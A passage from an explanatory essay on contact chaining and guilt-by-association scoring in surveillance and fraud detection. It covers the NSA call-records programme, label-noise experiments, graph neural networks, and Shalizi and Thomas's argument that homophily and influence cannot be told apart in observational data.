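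The 14 orders averaged about 1.4 million numbers each, for a total of 19 million. If each order had covered one seed and everyone had the same number of contacts, with no overlap, each person would have needed about 1,160 contacts to reach that average in two hops. An order could cover several seeds, which accounts for some of this high figure. Hubs probably explain much of the rest, though the published totals cannot confirm this.

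The programme's output was small by comparison. It cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action, and after the other it opened an investigation.

The NSA told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that traditional phone records were unlikely to reveal a suspect's complete social network because they left out other ways of communicating. For example, a search of these records would not find a person who communicated only through an encrypted messaging app, no matter how many hops it covered.

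The records also contained errors. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records obtained under the programme since 2015, because irregularities in the phone companies' data had given it records it had no authority to receive. Chaining makes such errors worse. If a company wrongly lists a number as a contact of the seed, and the agency sends that number back as a first-hop result, the next delivery will include the calls of everyone in contact with that number, possibly hundreds of people with no connection to the seed.

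The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019, citing its cost, its limited value and problems with the data. The legal authority expired in March 2020, except for investigations already under way. As of 2026 Congress has not revived it, so the US government has no general power under this law to order two-hop collection from phone companies. Investigators can still obtain the records of particular numbers by other means, such as subpoenas and national security letters, and build chains from those.

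### The case for chaining

Chaining may still be useful in general, despite the poor record of these two programmes. Board members Jane Nitze and Aditya Bamzai argued in a separate statement to the 2020 report that analysis of communications records, including searches over several hops, can "add significant intelligence value to national security investigations". Klein added that such analysis may become more important as encryption hides what people say. Both points concern communications records of all kinds, so they don't contradict the finding that phone records from this programme contributed little.

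The British evidence is more favourable. In the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), David Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined whether the UK's intelligence agencies needed four powers to collect data in bulk. One of these, bulk acquisition of communications data, resembles the NSA's original programme. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Report of Bulk Powers Review published* (2016), he found a proven operational case for three of the powers, including bulk acquisition, and a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, hacking into equipment.

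Anderson based his conclusions on closely examining many case studies. The UK government quotes his finding that bulk acquisition was "crucial in a variety of fields", including counter-terrorism and counter-espionage, and reports that he did not think targeted data could match it. He also concluded that, without bulk interception, one or more hostages in a kidnapping in Afghanistan would very probably have died before a rescue. Interception is a different power from the collection of call records, so this case is only indirect evidence for chaining.

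Anderson and the American board may both have been right, because they were looking at different programmes. The NSA queried about 300 seeds in 2012 and could use its database only to investigate terrorism. Britain's domestic security service, MI5, made 20,042 applications to use bulk communications data in 2015, and British agencies also used their powers to investigate espionage, organised crime and child sexual abuse. The British agencies therefore had more chances to benefit from the data.

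Anderson's remit was also narrower, since he was not asked whether the powers were desirable or what safeguards they needed. Case studies start from investigations in which the data may have helped, so they are poorly suited to counting the searches that led nowhere. Estimating how often a two-hop contact turns out to be an accomplice would require counting those searches as well as the successful ones.

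Chaining can also be used to rule people out. If investigators learn of a plot abroad and find that the suspects' phones have had no contact with anyone in the United States, they can focus elsewhere. Five of the twelve American cases were of this kind. The board accepted that such reassurance had some value, especially when time was short, but questioned whether it could justify collecting everyone's records.

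Phone records are better suited to checking whether a suspect has American contacts than to identifying accomplices, because they show contact but not anyone's role. If a search finds no American contacts, the suspect may have none, or may have used a second phone or a messaging app that the records don't cover.

### A hop count is not a test of role

The number of hops between a person and a known terrorist doesn't measure how suspicious that person is, though someone who reads "two hops from a known terrorist" may take it that way. We can see why by treating "within a given number of hops" as a test for undiscovered couriers in the ten-person example, where Felix is the only one.

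| Seed or seeds | Limit | People flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | One hop | Berta, Carl, Dina, Emil | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Anton | Two hops | Everyone else | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Emil, with Anton already known | One hop | Dina, Felix | 100% | 14% | 50% |

The one-hop rule fails completely when the search starts from Anton and does well when it starts from Emil, although the network, the role and the rule are the same. (The last row leaves out Anton because the police already know about him.) The results would also change if the police deleted Carl as a hub, ignored contacts who had called only once, or used a shorter period. The error rate of a hop limit therefore depends on the seeds, the data, the treatment of hubs and the role in question. An analyst can measure it only by fixing all of these and then checking the people flagged against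 what they really do.

The published figures on the American programmes provide no such check, because they cover only how many numbers the programmes received, how many reports they issued and whether those reports helped. The NSA's separate attempt to detect couriers by machine did not use chaining, so its results don't provide one either.

A hop limit can be a sensible way to choose whom to examine when there are few seeds, the hubs have been removed and investigators have other information to compare with the resulting list, as the FBI did with Moalin's number. But the hop count is the same for the organiser who calls Anton every day and the shopkeeper who sold him phone credit once. Telling them apart requires information about the contacts themselves, which methods that weigh a person's contacts try to use.

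## Scoring people by their contacts

Guilt-by-association scoring uses what investigators know about a person's contacts and how often the person deals with each one. In *Monitoring Business Activity*, Provost and Macskassy (2006) trace the idea to phone fraud detection, where programs gave an account a high score if it called the same numbers as known fraudulent accounts. They extended it to terrorist networks in a project for the US Air Force.

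The program ranks people by how likely they are to be malicious, which in its data meant belonging to a terrorist group. A high score is therefore at most evidence that someone belongs to such a group, not evidence of their role in it.

### How suspicion spreads

A person's score is the weighted average of their contacts' scores:

score of *i* = (sum over contacts *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ × score of *j*) / (sum over contacts *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ)

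The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of known interactions between *i* and *j*. Anyone already labelled malicious has a fixed score of 1, and anyone known to be benign would have a fixed score of 0. Everyone else starts at 0.01.

In a large network, most people have no contact whose status is known, so a single calculation reveals little about them. The program therefore repeats the calculation, computing everyone's new score from the previous round's scores. With each round, a known person's status affects the scores of people one link further away.

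The table shows two rounds for six people from the ten-person example, with invented numbers of calls.

| Person | What the person does | Calls with | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | Courier, already known | Berta 8, Emil 4, Carl 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Berta | Anton's sister | Anton 8, Iris 2 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Iris | Berta's colleague | Berta 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
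| Emil | Organiser | Anton 4, Felix 6 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Felix | Second courier | Emil 6, Carl 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Carl | Shopkeeper | Anton 1, Felix 4 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In round 1, Berta's score is (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.01) / 10, or about 0.80. Felix has no direct contact with Anton, so his score rises only in round 2, when it becomes (6 × 0.41 + 4 × 0.21) / 10, or about 0.33.

The call counts help to separate Emil from Carl, but the two highest scores among the unknown people belong to Anton's sister, Berta, and her colleague Iris. Iris has never spoken to Anton. Her score of 0.80 is the same as Berta's because Berta is her only contact.

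The example also shows the problem with having no benign labels. Because only Anton's score is fixed, everyone connected to him would reach 1 after enough rounds. The ranking therefore depends on how quickly each score rises before the program stops. If the police had cleared Berta and fixed her score at 0, Iris's score would also have dropped to 0, leaving Emil and Felix at the top.

Provost and Macskassy's program ran for 100 rounds. To keep scores from swinging back and forth, it mixed each new average with the person's old score and gave the average slightly less weight each time.

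### Gathering more data on the highest scorers

The program also chose whom to investigate next. It began with a partial set of records and could request more about anyone, which in real life might mean a subpoena, a wiretap or an interview. It first requested records on everyone labelled malicious and recalculated the scores. It then requested records on the 50 highest scorers it had not yet looked up, rescored everyone, and repeated this until it had looked up everybody or completed 25 passes.

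Scoring in several passes saves money and intrudes on fewer people than collecting everything. It is also a common reply to the objection that most people flagged for a rare role will be innocent. But the program collects the most information about people already under suspicion, so an early mistake can determine which records it collects afterwards.

### The test on eleven simulated worlds

Provost and Macskassy tested the program on eleven data sets from a simulator that another contractor had built for the Air Force. Each data set contained about 1,000 to 17,000 people, some of whom belonged to terrorist groups. The simulator hid part of the truth and could label innocent people "malicious", so these seeds directly test the effect of label noise.

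The table shows how many of the 100 highest-ranked people were truly malicious. "Start" is the ranking from the initial records, "seeds" is the ranking after the program had looked up everyone labelled malicious, and "end" is the ranking from the final pass.

| Data set | Share of population malicious | Share of seeds wrong | Start | Seeds | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5048 | 16% | 0% | 86 | 98 | 100 |
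| 5049 | 27% | 0% | 59 | 78 | 100 |
| 5062 | 29% | 0% | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| 5065 | 47% | 6% | 93 | 80 | 84 |
| 5066 | 48% | 12% | 55 | 77 | 84 |
| 5063 | 28% | 25% | 56 | 42 | 34 |
| 5046 | 11% | 27% | 21 | 51 | 99 |
| 5053 | 27% | 65% | 21 | 46 | 4 |
| 5056 | 29% | 69% | 22 | 36 | 18 |
| 5052 | 28% | 72% | 32 | 45 | 1 |
| 5050 | 31% | 77% | 23 | 44 | 5 |

With accurate seeds, the 100 people ranked highest at the end were all malicious in every world. The AUC, which covers the whole ranking, ranged from just below 0.8 to almost 1. With moderate label noise, the AUC generally started no better than chance (0.5) and rose to around 0.8 as the program gathered data. In the four noisiest worlds, it ended far below 0.5.

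Lists with similar AUCs can differ greatly at the top. Sets 5046 and 5063 had similar AUCs and similar shares of wrong seeds, but the final top 100 contained 99 malicious people in one and 34 in the other. For an analyst with time to examine only 100 people, the first list would have been excellent, but the second little better than a random selection.

Two features of the test made it easier than a real search. Between 11% and 48% of the people in these worlds were malicious, so a random list of 100 would have contained about 11 to 48 of them. The AUC also left out anyone who had not yet appeared in the records or had no known ties, so a terrorist who avoided all recorded contact would not have counted as a miss. In set 5046, the initial records covered 4,212 of 13,236 people.

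The simulator also favoured the method by making malicious people communicate as much as benign people but with far fewer others, so a large share of their interactions was with each other. Provost and Macskassy report that early versions of the program found every suspicious person, which led the developers to change the simulator. They also mention that a follow-up paper corrected some methodological shortcomings and produced better results.

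Real groups may not be so closed. Provost and Macskassy concluded that the scores did not perform well enough on all the data sets to justify direct action, but deserved consideration as a new source of evidence. In November 2005, a consultant told them that intelligence analysts wanted to try the software on classified data, but Provost and Macskassy had heard nothing further when they wrote their report.

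### How wrong seeds reverse a ranking

An AUC far below 0.5 means that the program found a real pattern but ranked people in the wrong order. In set 5050, all 439 people in the initial records were labeled "malicious", although 336 of them were innocent. The program therefore gave high scores to the contacts of innocent people, and those contacts were mostly innocent too. Reversing the scores would have produced a good ranking in three of the four noisiest worlds.

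A short calculation shows when this can happen. Let *a* be the share of a malicious person's contacts who are malicious, and *b* the same share for a benign person. Let *p* be the share of malicious people who carry the label, and *q* the share of benign people who carry it by mistake. If the labels fall at random within each group, then after one round, ignoring the small starting scores:

average score of the malicious − average score of the benign = (*a* − *b*)(*p* − *q*)

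Homophily makes *a* larger than *b*, so the ranking tends to place malicious people above benign ones only if *p* is larger than *q*. In set 5046, 9.6% of malicious people and 0.4% of benign people were labeled as seeds. More than a quarter of the seeds were benign, but a malicious person was still about 22 times as likely to be a seed as a benign one. In set 5050, the figures were 33% and 49%, so *p* − *q* was negative and stronger homophily would have made the ranking worse.

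This does not explain every case. In set 5053, the ranking reversed even though malicious people were more likely to carry the label (42% against 30%). Even in set 5050, the number of malicious people in the top 100 first rose from 23 to 44. The later purchases of data probably caused much of the reversal. At that point, 56 of the top 100 were innocent, and looking them up would have brought in their mostly innocent contacts, who then received high scores.

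An analyst running the program would have had trouble noticing the reversal, because the calculation runs normally, the scores converge, and the highest scorers have many ties to people with the label. The analyst would find the problem only by independently checking some of the people ranked.

### Seeds of known innocence, or no seeds at all

Microsoft uses guilt-by-association scoring on a large scale to find the infrastructure behind cyberattacks. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes the system, TITAN, which scores files, internet addresses, emails and similar items from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious). Unknown items start at 0.5. On average, 58% of items start with a benign score and 3% with a malicious one, so scores can fall as well as rise.

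In TITAN, a link between an alert and an internet address also loses weight steadily and disappears after at most 12 hours. This reduces the chance that an innocent user comes under suspicion because of an address that an attacker no longer uses.

Freitas and Gharib report 99% precision when the system's output is used to disrupt attacks, based on customer feedback and expert review. But the conditions are unusually favourable, because security companies can examine a suspicious file directly and have huge numbers of items already known to be harmless. Police rarely have an equivalent list of people they have confirmed to be uninvolved.

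Another way to avoid wrong seeds is to use none. In *An expert system for detecting automobile insurance fraud using social network analysis*, Šubelj, Furlan and Bajec (2011) built a network from police records of car collisions. Their program first looks for connected groups with a suspicious structure, then scores the people and vehicles in each group by their own characteristics and those of their neighbours. Experts supply the signs of fraud, so the program doesn't need confirmed fraudsters to learn from.

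Errors then come from the experts' assumptions rather than from the labels. Staged collisions tend to occur late at night and involve young men with several passengers, but some genuine accidents also fit that description. Šubelj and colleagues hold that fully automatic detection is impossible in practice and leave the final judgement to an investigator.

### What graph neural networks add

Information about a person does not always correct a misleading score from their contacts. Provost and Macskassy tested this by giving each unknown person a starting score that imitated the output of a profiling system. Even when these scores separated malicious from benign people almost perfectly, they improved the results in only three of the eleven worlds, because the influence of the fixed labels spread through the network and outweighed them.

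A graph neural network deals with this by learning from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of information. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it, such as the age of a bank account and its type. In a simple version, every layer of the network updates the list as follows:

new list for *i* = *f*(**A** × own list + **B** × average of the contacts' lists)

**A** and **B** are tables of weights that the program adjusts during training, and *f* is a fixed function that lets the program learn more than simple sums. One layer brings in information from one hop away, two layers from two hops, and so on. A last step turns the final list into a probability that the node holds the role. Guilt-by-association scoring resembles a very simple case, in which each list is a single score, **A** is zero, and nothing is learned.

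Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, used such a model to look for money mules, bank customers whose accounts pass on criminal funds. Their data from Indian banks included 94,063 usable labelled accounts, of which 2,488 (2.6%) were confirmed mules. The model could use information up to three hops from an account, following its transactions to the other parties and shared addresses or postcodes to other accounts.

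They compared the graph model with boosted decision trees, a standard method that worked from a summary of each account. All the models had the same labels and the same cut-off date for each account, so none could use evidence recorded after the bank had flagged it. On accounts held back for testing, the graph model found about 90% of the mules, with a precision of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It found 115 more mules than the best tree model, out of roughly 370 in the test set.

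Two of the tree models did better than the graph model over the first hundred alerts, so a bank that could investigate only a hundred accounts would have had no reason to prefer the graph model. Its advantage came further down the ranking, where the tree models' precision fell.

One design choice leaves some doubt about the size of the gain. A mule's visible history ended one day before the bank flagged it, while an ordinary account's ended one day before its last transaction. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that the model could learn patterns in how they assigned these dates, in which case some of its success would come from the dates rather than the accounts' connections.

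Research on Bitcoin is much less favourable. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, re-examined a widely used set of 46,564 labelled transactions released by the analytics company Elliptic. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an F1 score of 0.82 using each transaction's features alone, while the best graph neural network reached 0.69. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

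Maganti also rewired the ties at random, which raised one graph model's F1 from 0.29 to 0.38, and removing the ties raised it to 0.32. The suggested explanation is that fraudulent transactions are surrounded by lawful ones, so averaging over their neighbours makes them look lawful. The rewiring result is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because this version of the model performed far worse than the best one even with the real ties.

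In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), measures of network position also added little to transaction features. On the Elliptic data, the AUC was 0.847 with transaction features alone, 0.562 with network position alone, and 0.853 with both.

These studies show that a more elaborate use of the network in Bitcoin data can add little or even worsen the results. They don't show that connections are useless, because some of the features treated as individual already summarise a transaction's neighbours. The nodes are transactions, so the results apply to people only indirectly. Shared addresses and counterparties may be much more informative about mule accounts than a payment link is about a Bitcoin transaction.

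Learning weights from data cannot correct bad labels or missing ties. If a bank has never caught a certain kind of money mule, those accounts are labeled innocent in the training data, and the model learns to ignore similar accounts. Even a correct alert does not show what the customer knew. Ahmad and Deodhar note that some mules take a cut, while a few never learn what their account was used for.

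### When friends differ but friends of friends are alike

Methods that average over immediate contacts work best when people with the same role deal with each other, but couriers may have good reason not to. Suppose a dispatcher phones ten couriers, who never phone one another. Then no courier has another courier as a contact, but each is two hops from the other nine.

Altenburger and Ugander (2018), in *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends*, identified a general version of this pattern. Monophily ("love of one") means that some people strongly prefer contacts of a particular kind, whatever kind they are themselves. Two people chosen by the same such person are likely to resemble each other, even if neither resembles the person who chose them, so this similarity can occur without any homophily.

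The first version of the paper, *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender* (Altenburger and Ugander, 2017), tested this by predicting gender in the 2005 Facebook networks of 97 US colleges. Students had only a slight tendency to befriend their own gender. At Amherst College, 55% of women's ties were to women and 51% of men's were to men, compared with about 50% in a random mix. But individuals varied more than chance would produce, with some having mostly female friends and others mostly male.

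One method scored a student by the known genders of their friends. The other used friends of friends, counting each person once for every friend they shared with the student. The second method did considerably better across the colleges. In simulated networks with monophily and no homophily, the first method had no predictive power, while the second still worked well.

In the full ten-person example, Felix shares two contacts with Anton, Emil and Carl. Nobody else shares more than one, so ranking people by number of shared contacts puts Felix, the second courier, first. However, one of these contacts is the shopkeeper, who would link Anton to any regular customer. If the score is instead the share of a person's two-hop routes that lead to Anton, Iris comes first with 100%, because her only two-hop route to another person goes through Berta to him.

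It is unclear whether criminal networks generally have this structure. Altenburger and Ugander examined a communication network around the militant leader Noordin Top, with 47 members of his group and 27 non-members. Members showed strong homophily, with 89% of their ties going to other members, but monophily was not statistically significant. The network is too small to rule out monophily, and the data concern membership rather than role. Within a group where everyone is a member, couriers who share a dispatcher could still resemble each other in role.

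The finding also means that private information is harder to protect. Even if someone hides a trait and their friends reveal nothing about it, those friends' other contacts can still expose it. If an investigator finds no known couriers among a person's contacts, that is weak evidence that the person isn't a courier.

### Allowing for coincidence

Two people can share contacts or habits just because those contacts or habits are popular. A null model estimates how much similarity chance alone would produce, so analysts can look for pairs that exceed it. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, used this approach to look for social media accounts that covertly work together to push a message, without starting from accounts already known to be involved.

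The method first counts how often each account retweeted each post, used each hashtag and shared each link. If *N* accounts are in the data and *n* of them used an item, its weight is ln(1 + *N*/*n*), so rare items count for more. Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that ten accounts used has a weight of 4.6, while one that 500 used has a weight of 1.1. The method then gives each pair of accounts a similarity between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (the same items in the same proportions).

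High similarity is not yet suspicious, because very active accounts overlap by accident. The researchers therefore simulated 100,000 pairs with the same levels of activity, drawing their items at random according to popularity. They calculated a p-value for each real pair:

*p* = (1 + number of simulated pairs at least as similar) / (1 + 100,000)

In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, so chance would rarely produce so much overlap. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, so nearly all the simulated pairs were at least as similar. A fixed similarity threshold would have treated the two pairs alike. The same reasoning could help with hubs in phone records, since the fact that two people both called voicemail would count for very little.

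The best-performing version multiplies a pair's p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then scores each account by multiplying the results across all the accounts with which it shares anything. The smaller the product, the more suspicious the account. Silva and colleagues warn that the product is no longer a true probability, because the pieces of evidence are not independent. An account can also look suspicious just because it has many partners. One with 20 unremarkable partners, each with a p-value of 0.5, gets a product of about 0.000001, which makes it look more suspicious than an account with a single, highly suspicious partner at 0.0001.

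The researchers tested the method on nine operations that a platform had attributed to six state actors, together with control accounts that had posted on related topics at similar times. The data contained about 152,000 accounts and 19 million posts. After removing accounts with too little activity to compare, they had just under 10,000 left. The AUC averaged about 0.75 but varied widely.

| Operation | Operation accounts tested | Control accounts tested | AUC |
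|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 |

The filtering matters as much here as excluding people without ties did in the simulated worlds. Operation accounts made up about 6% of the original data but half of the accounts tested. In the Chinese case, the filter removed 575 of the 699 operation accounts because they had left too few traces, so the AUC does not measure whether the method could have found them.

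In the Iran 6 data, ordinary accounts tended to look more coordinated than the accounts in the operation. The method uses no seed accounts, so incorrect seeds can't have caused this. Silva and colleagues don't explain this case, but they point out that their null model ignores topics and communities. Supporters of the same cause may share the same links and hashtags without any contact, and the method would then find far more overlap than the null model predicts from chance.

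## Why linked people are alike, and why the data cannot say

Guilt-by-association scoring relies on linked people being alike, but the calculation is the same whatever makes them alike. The reason matters when someone explains a score ("his contacts recruited him") or acts on it ("arrest the recruiter and the others will stop"). Both statements assume that contacts influence each other, but contact records usually fit several other explanations equally well.

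### Six reasons to jump off a bridge

Shalizi and Thomas set out the alternatives using a question that parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? In their example, a boy called Ian might truthfully answer yes for any of six reasons:

- Joey's example inspired Ian (influence).
- Joey infected Ian with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling (biological contagion).
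- They became friends because they both like jumping off bridges (homophily on the behaviour itself).
- They met through a thrill-seeking club whose membership list is public (homophily on a recorded trait).
- They became friends through a love of roller coasters. It comes from a taste for thrills that nobody has recorded, and that also leads them to jump (latent homophily).
- They were both on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was tearing itself apart and jumping was safer than staying (a common external cause).

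If Joey had inspired or infected Ian, restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian off the bridge. Under the other explanations, it would make no difference. Shalizi adds in a plain-language account of the work, *Return of "Homophily, Contagion, Confounding"* (2010), that under homophily the friendship is only a clue to what Joey's friend is already like.

In the ten-person example, Emil, the organiser, may have recruited Felix, the second courier, or both may have grown up on an estate where gangs did much of the hiring. Their phone records could look the same either way.

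### The proof

Shalizi and Thomas's proof concerns two people, *i* (Ian) and *j* (Joey), and four kinds of variable.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the records? |
|---|---|---|
| *X*ᵢ | Lasting traits that nobody has recorded, such as a taste for risk | No |
| *Z*ᵢ | Lasting traits that are on record, such as age | Yes |
| *A*ᵢⱼ | 1 if *i* regards *j* as a friend, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| *Y*ᵢ(*t*) | What *i* does at time *t*, such as jumping or not | Yes |

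A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. This one has four important kinds of arrow:

- *X*ᵢ → *A*ᵢⱼ ← *X*ⱼ. Both people's hidden traits affect whether they become friends.
- *X*ᵢ → *Y*ᵢ(*t*). Each person's hidden traits affect that person's behaviour.
- *Y*ᵢ(*t*−1) → *Y*ᵢ(*t*). Each person's past behaviour affects their present behaviour.
- *Y*ⱼ(*t*−1) → *Y*ᵢ(*t*). Joey's past behaviour affects Ian's present behaviour, but only if they have a tie. This arrow is influence, which researchers want to measure.

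Influence would make Joey's earlier behaviour a predictor of Ian's. But there is another route between the two:

*Y*ⱼ(*t*−1) ← *X*ⱼ → *A*ᵢⱼ ← *X*ᵢ → *Y*ᵢ(*t*)

Joey's jump is evidence that he likes risk. Because he and Ian are friends, it is also evidence that Ian likes risk and is therefore more likely to jump, even if Joey has no effect on Ian.

The route is open only because the researcher is looking at friends. Two people picked at random may have unrelated tastes for risk, but a friendship depends on the tastes of both people. Statisticians call such a common effect of two causes a collider, and selecting cases by a collider makes its causes informative about each other. If only people with similar tastes become friends, we can infer from Joey's love of risk that his friend Ian loves it too, but nothing about a stranger. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational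 data* points out that every analysis of linked pairs selects on the tie in this way.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. The effect of influence is not identifiable here, because different combinations of influence and latent homophily can produce exactly the same pattern of ties and behaviour. Shalizi and Thomas show that the two remain confounded even if the researcher controls for Ian's past behaviour or for the recorded traits, lets ties and traits change over time, adds a third person, or assumes that all the relationships between variables are linear.

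A researcher could control for homophily by recording either all the traits that affect behaviour or all the traits that affect ties, but it is hard to know that none is missing. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a 2009 study in which Sinan Aral and colleagues examined whether instant-messaging users adopted an online service because their friends had. Aral's team matched users on 46 recorded characteristics, then compared those whose friends had adopted the service with those whose friends had not. Matching dealt with homophily on those characteristics, but the effect of any unrecorded trait that affected both friendship and adoption would still have looked like influence.

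### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose the police have records on 1,000 separate pairs of friends. In each pair, one person has not carried drugs so far, and the other, the contact, may or may not have carried them in the spring. By autumn, some of the people who had not carried drugs have started.

| | Contact carried in spring | Contact did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 200 | 800 |
| Person started by autumn | 60 (30%) | 60 (7.5%) |

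People whose contact carried drugs are four times as likely to start, and at least two quite different worlds would produce this table.

In the recruitment world, everyone has a 7.5% chance of starting to carry unprompted. An offer of work from a contact who already carries raises the chance of starting to 30%.

In the background world, nobody influences anyone else. Some people grew up near a port where gangs hire, the police don't know which people did, and people make friends only with others of the same background. In 400 pairs, both people come from the port. The contact carries drugs in the spring in half of these pairs, and 30% of the friends start carrying by autumn whether or not their contact did. Nobody in the other 600 pairs ever carries. As a result, 60 of the 200 friends whose contact carried start carrying, as do 60 of the 800 whose contact did not.

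Data on more pairs would make the 30% and 7.5% estimates more precise, but recruitment and shared background both predict those figures. A mix of the two fits them too. The police could tell these explanations apart by finding out who grew up near the port. If shared background explains the whole gap, 30% of people from the port start carrying whether or not their contact carried, so the gap disappears when the police compare people with the same background.

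Influence may still be common. In *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, an annotated reading list last updated in 2025, Shalizi is "convinced that social influence happens" but thinks most social-scientific studies of it are uninformative or at best "suggestive".

### Influence from a whole group

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. He asked whether researchers can tell how much a person's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of their group. According to Shalizi and Thomas, researchers generally cannot tell without strong assumptions about the form of the relationship, and sometimes cannot tell even with them.

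A little algebra shows why. Suppose each person's involvement in crime depends on their own poverty and on how involved their neighbours are:

involvement = own poverty + ½ × average involvement in the neighbourhood

Averaging both sides over the neighbourhood shows that average involvement must be twice average poverty. Substituting this back gives:

involvement = own poverty + average poverty in the neighbourhood

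The new equation also describes a place where nobody's involvement affects anyone else's, but poor neighbourhoods have fewer jobs and therefore more crime. Each resident's level of involvement is exactly the same in both places.

Shalizi and Thomas proved that a network does not solve the problem when latent homophily is present, even though records of individual ties contain more information than group averages.

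### The argument from one-sided friendships

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler's 2007 study of obesity is the best-known attempt to measure influence by observation. It used the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health study whose participants had named friends. VanderWeele and An (2013), in *Social Networks and Causal Inference*, report its main result: a person's chance of being obese rose by 57% (95% confidence interval 6% to 123%) if a friend was obese in the same interval.

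Christakis and Fowler tried to account for homophily by controlling for whether the friend had been obese earlier. They reasoned that any trait that brought two people together should already show in the friend's earlier weight. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* gives a counterexample in which two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because recent injuries have stopped them both from running. Pat gains weight, and some months later so does Lee. Pat appears to have influenced Lee, and controlling for earlier weight does not correct this because their earlier weights do not reveal the injuries.

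Their answer to shared surroundings was more ingenious. If a new fast-food restaurant makes two friends gain weight, it should not matter which of them named the other. But in the Framingham data, the named friend's weight predicted the namer's weight better than the reverse, as one would expect if people follow those they regard as friends. Phone records also show who called whom, so an analyst could reason the same way. If callers came to resemble the people they call more than the reverse, the analyst would conclude that the people they call are leading them.

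Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on simulated people who had no influence on each other. Each of 400 people had a hidden trait, *X*, between 0 and 1. Two people with the same value had a 50% chance of being acquainted, and two at opposite extremes about 5%. Each person then named one acquaintance as a friend, favoring people near the middle of the range. Everyone's outcome started at (*X* − 0.5)³ and rose by 0.4*X* at each of two later steps, with a little random noise each time.

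The researchers then tried to predict each person's final outcome from the earlier outcomes of that person and of the people they had named or who had named them. They repeated this 5,000 times, with new people and a new network each time. On average, the coefficient for the effect of the named friend on the namer was 0.0257, and the coefficient in the other direction was 0.0019. The first coefficient was larger in about 77% of runs, a pattern Christakis and Fowler had taken as a sign of influence. An unbiased method would give about 50%. The 77% counts every run with a positive difference, however small, so it is not the share in which a test would have found a significant effect. The apparent effect was largest for friends who named each other, which also matches the Framingham pattern.

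The asymmetry arises because people prefer to name someone near the middle of the trait's range, so a person whose friend does not name them back tends to have a more extreme trait than that friend. The outcome changes faster with the trait in some parts of the range than in others, so the two people's outcomes don't predict each other equally well. Shalizi and Thomas did not choose the settings to make the effect large. Controlling for more of each person's past shrank the asymmetry but did not remove it. They suggest that a very large asymmetry might still be evidence of influence, if someone could work out how much homophily alone can produce.

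Critics found other problems with the obesity study. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher, whose work VanderWeele and An describe, applied the same kind of method to teenagers and found that acne, headaches and height also seemed to spread between friends. Hans Noel and Brendan Nyhan showed that when friendships end because people grow apart, the result can look like influence, although this matters less in Framingham, where most friendships lasted. Christakis has continued to defend the work. In a reply reproduced in *Here's a useful response by Christakis to criticisms of the contagion-of-obesity claims* (2024), he accepts that methods for observational data still need assumptions, as his did in 2007, and says he would welcome a better method.

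### When an irrelevant trait predicts a choice

Influence and homophily together can also make a trait appear to cause behaviour when it does not. Shalizi and Thomas show this with a second simulation, in which each person has one of two fixed traits and makes one of two choices. People with the same trait are more likely to have ties. The choices begin as coin flips, unrelated to the traits. At each step, one person picked at random copies the choice of a random contact or, very rarely, makes the opposite choice.

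In a network of 100 people, each choice became concentrated in one of the two trait groups within a few hundred steps. Anyone who surveyed them would have found that the trait predicted the choice. In one run, the association was statistically significant in one direction and later in the other. A similar network without homophily produced much smaller associations.

Courier work could spread in the same way. Suppose a trafficking group's first few couriers happen to come from one town, and each later courier joins through a friend. Most couriers will come from that town, and a program that uses home towns will predict quite well who is a courier. An analyst might conclude that something about the town produces couriers, when the only reason is that the first few came from there. If recruitment moved to another circle of friends, the prediction could fail, as the reversal in the simulation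 suggests.

### Testing for influence without measuring it

Some researchers have replied that observational data can at least show whether any influence exists. The statistician Russell Lyons had objected to Christakis and Fowler's equations, showing that they were generally consistent with each other only if influence was zero. The equations used a friend's current weight to explain a person's current weight, so the same measurement could be an effect in one equation and a cause in another.

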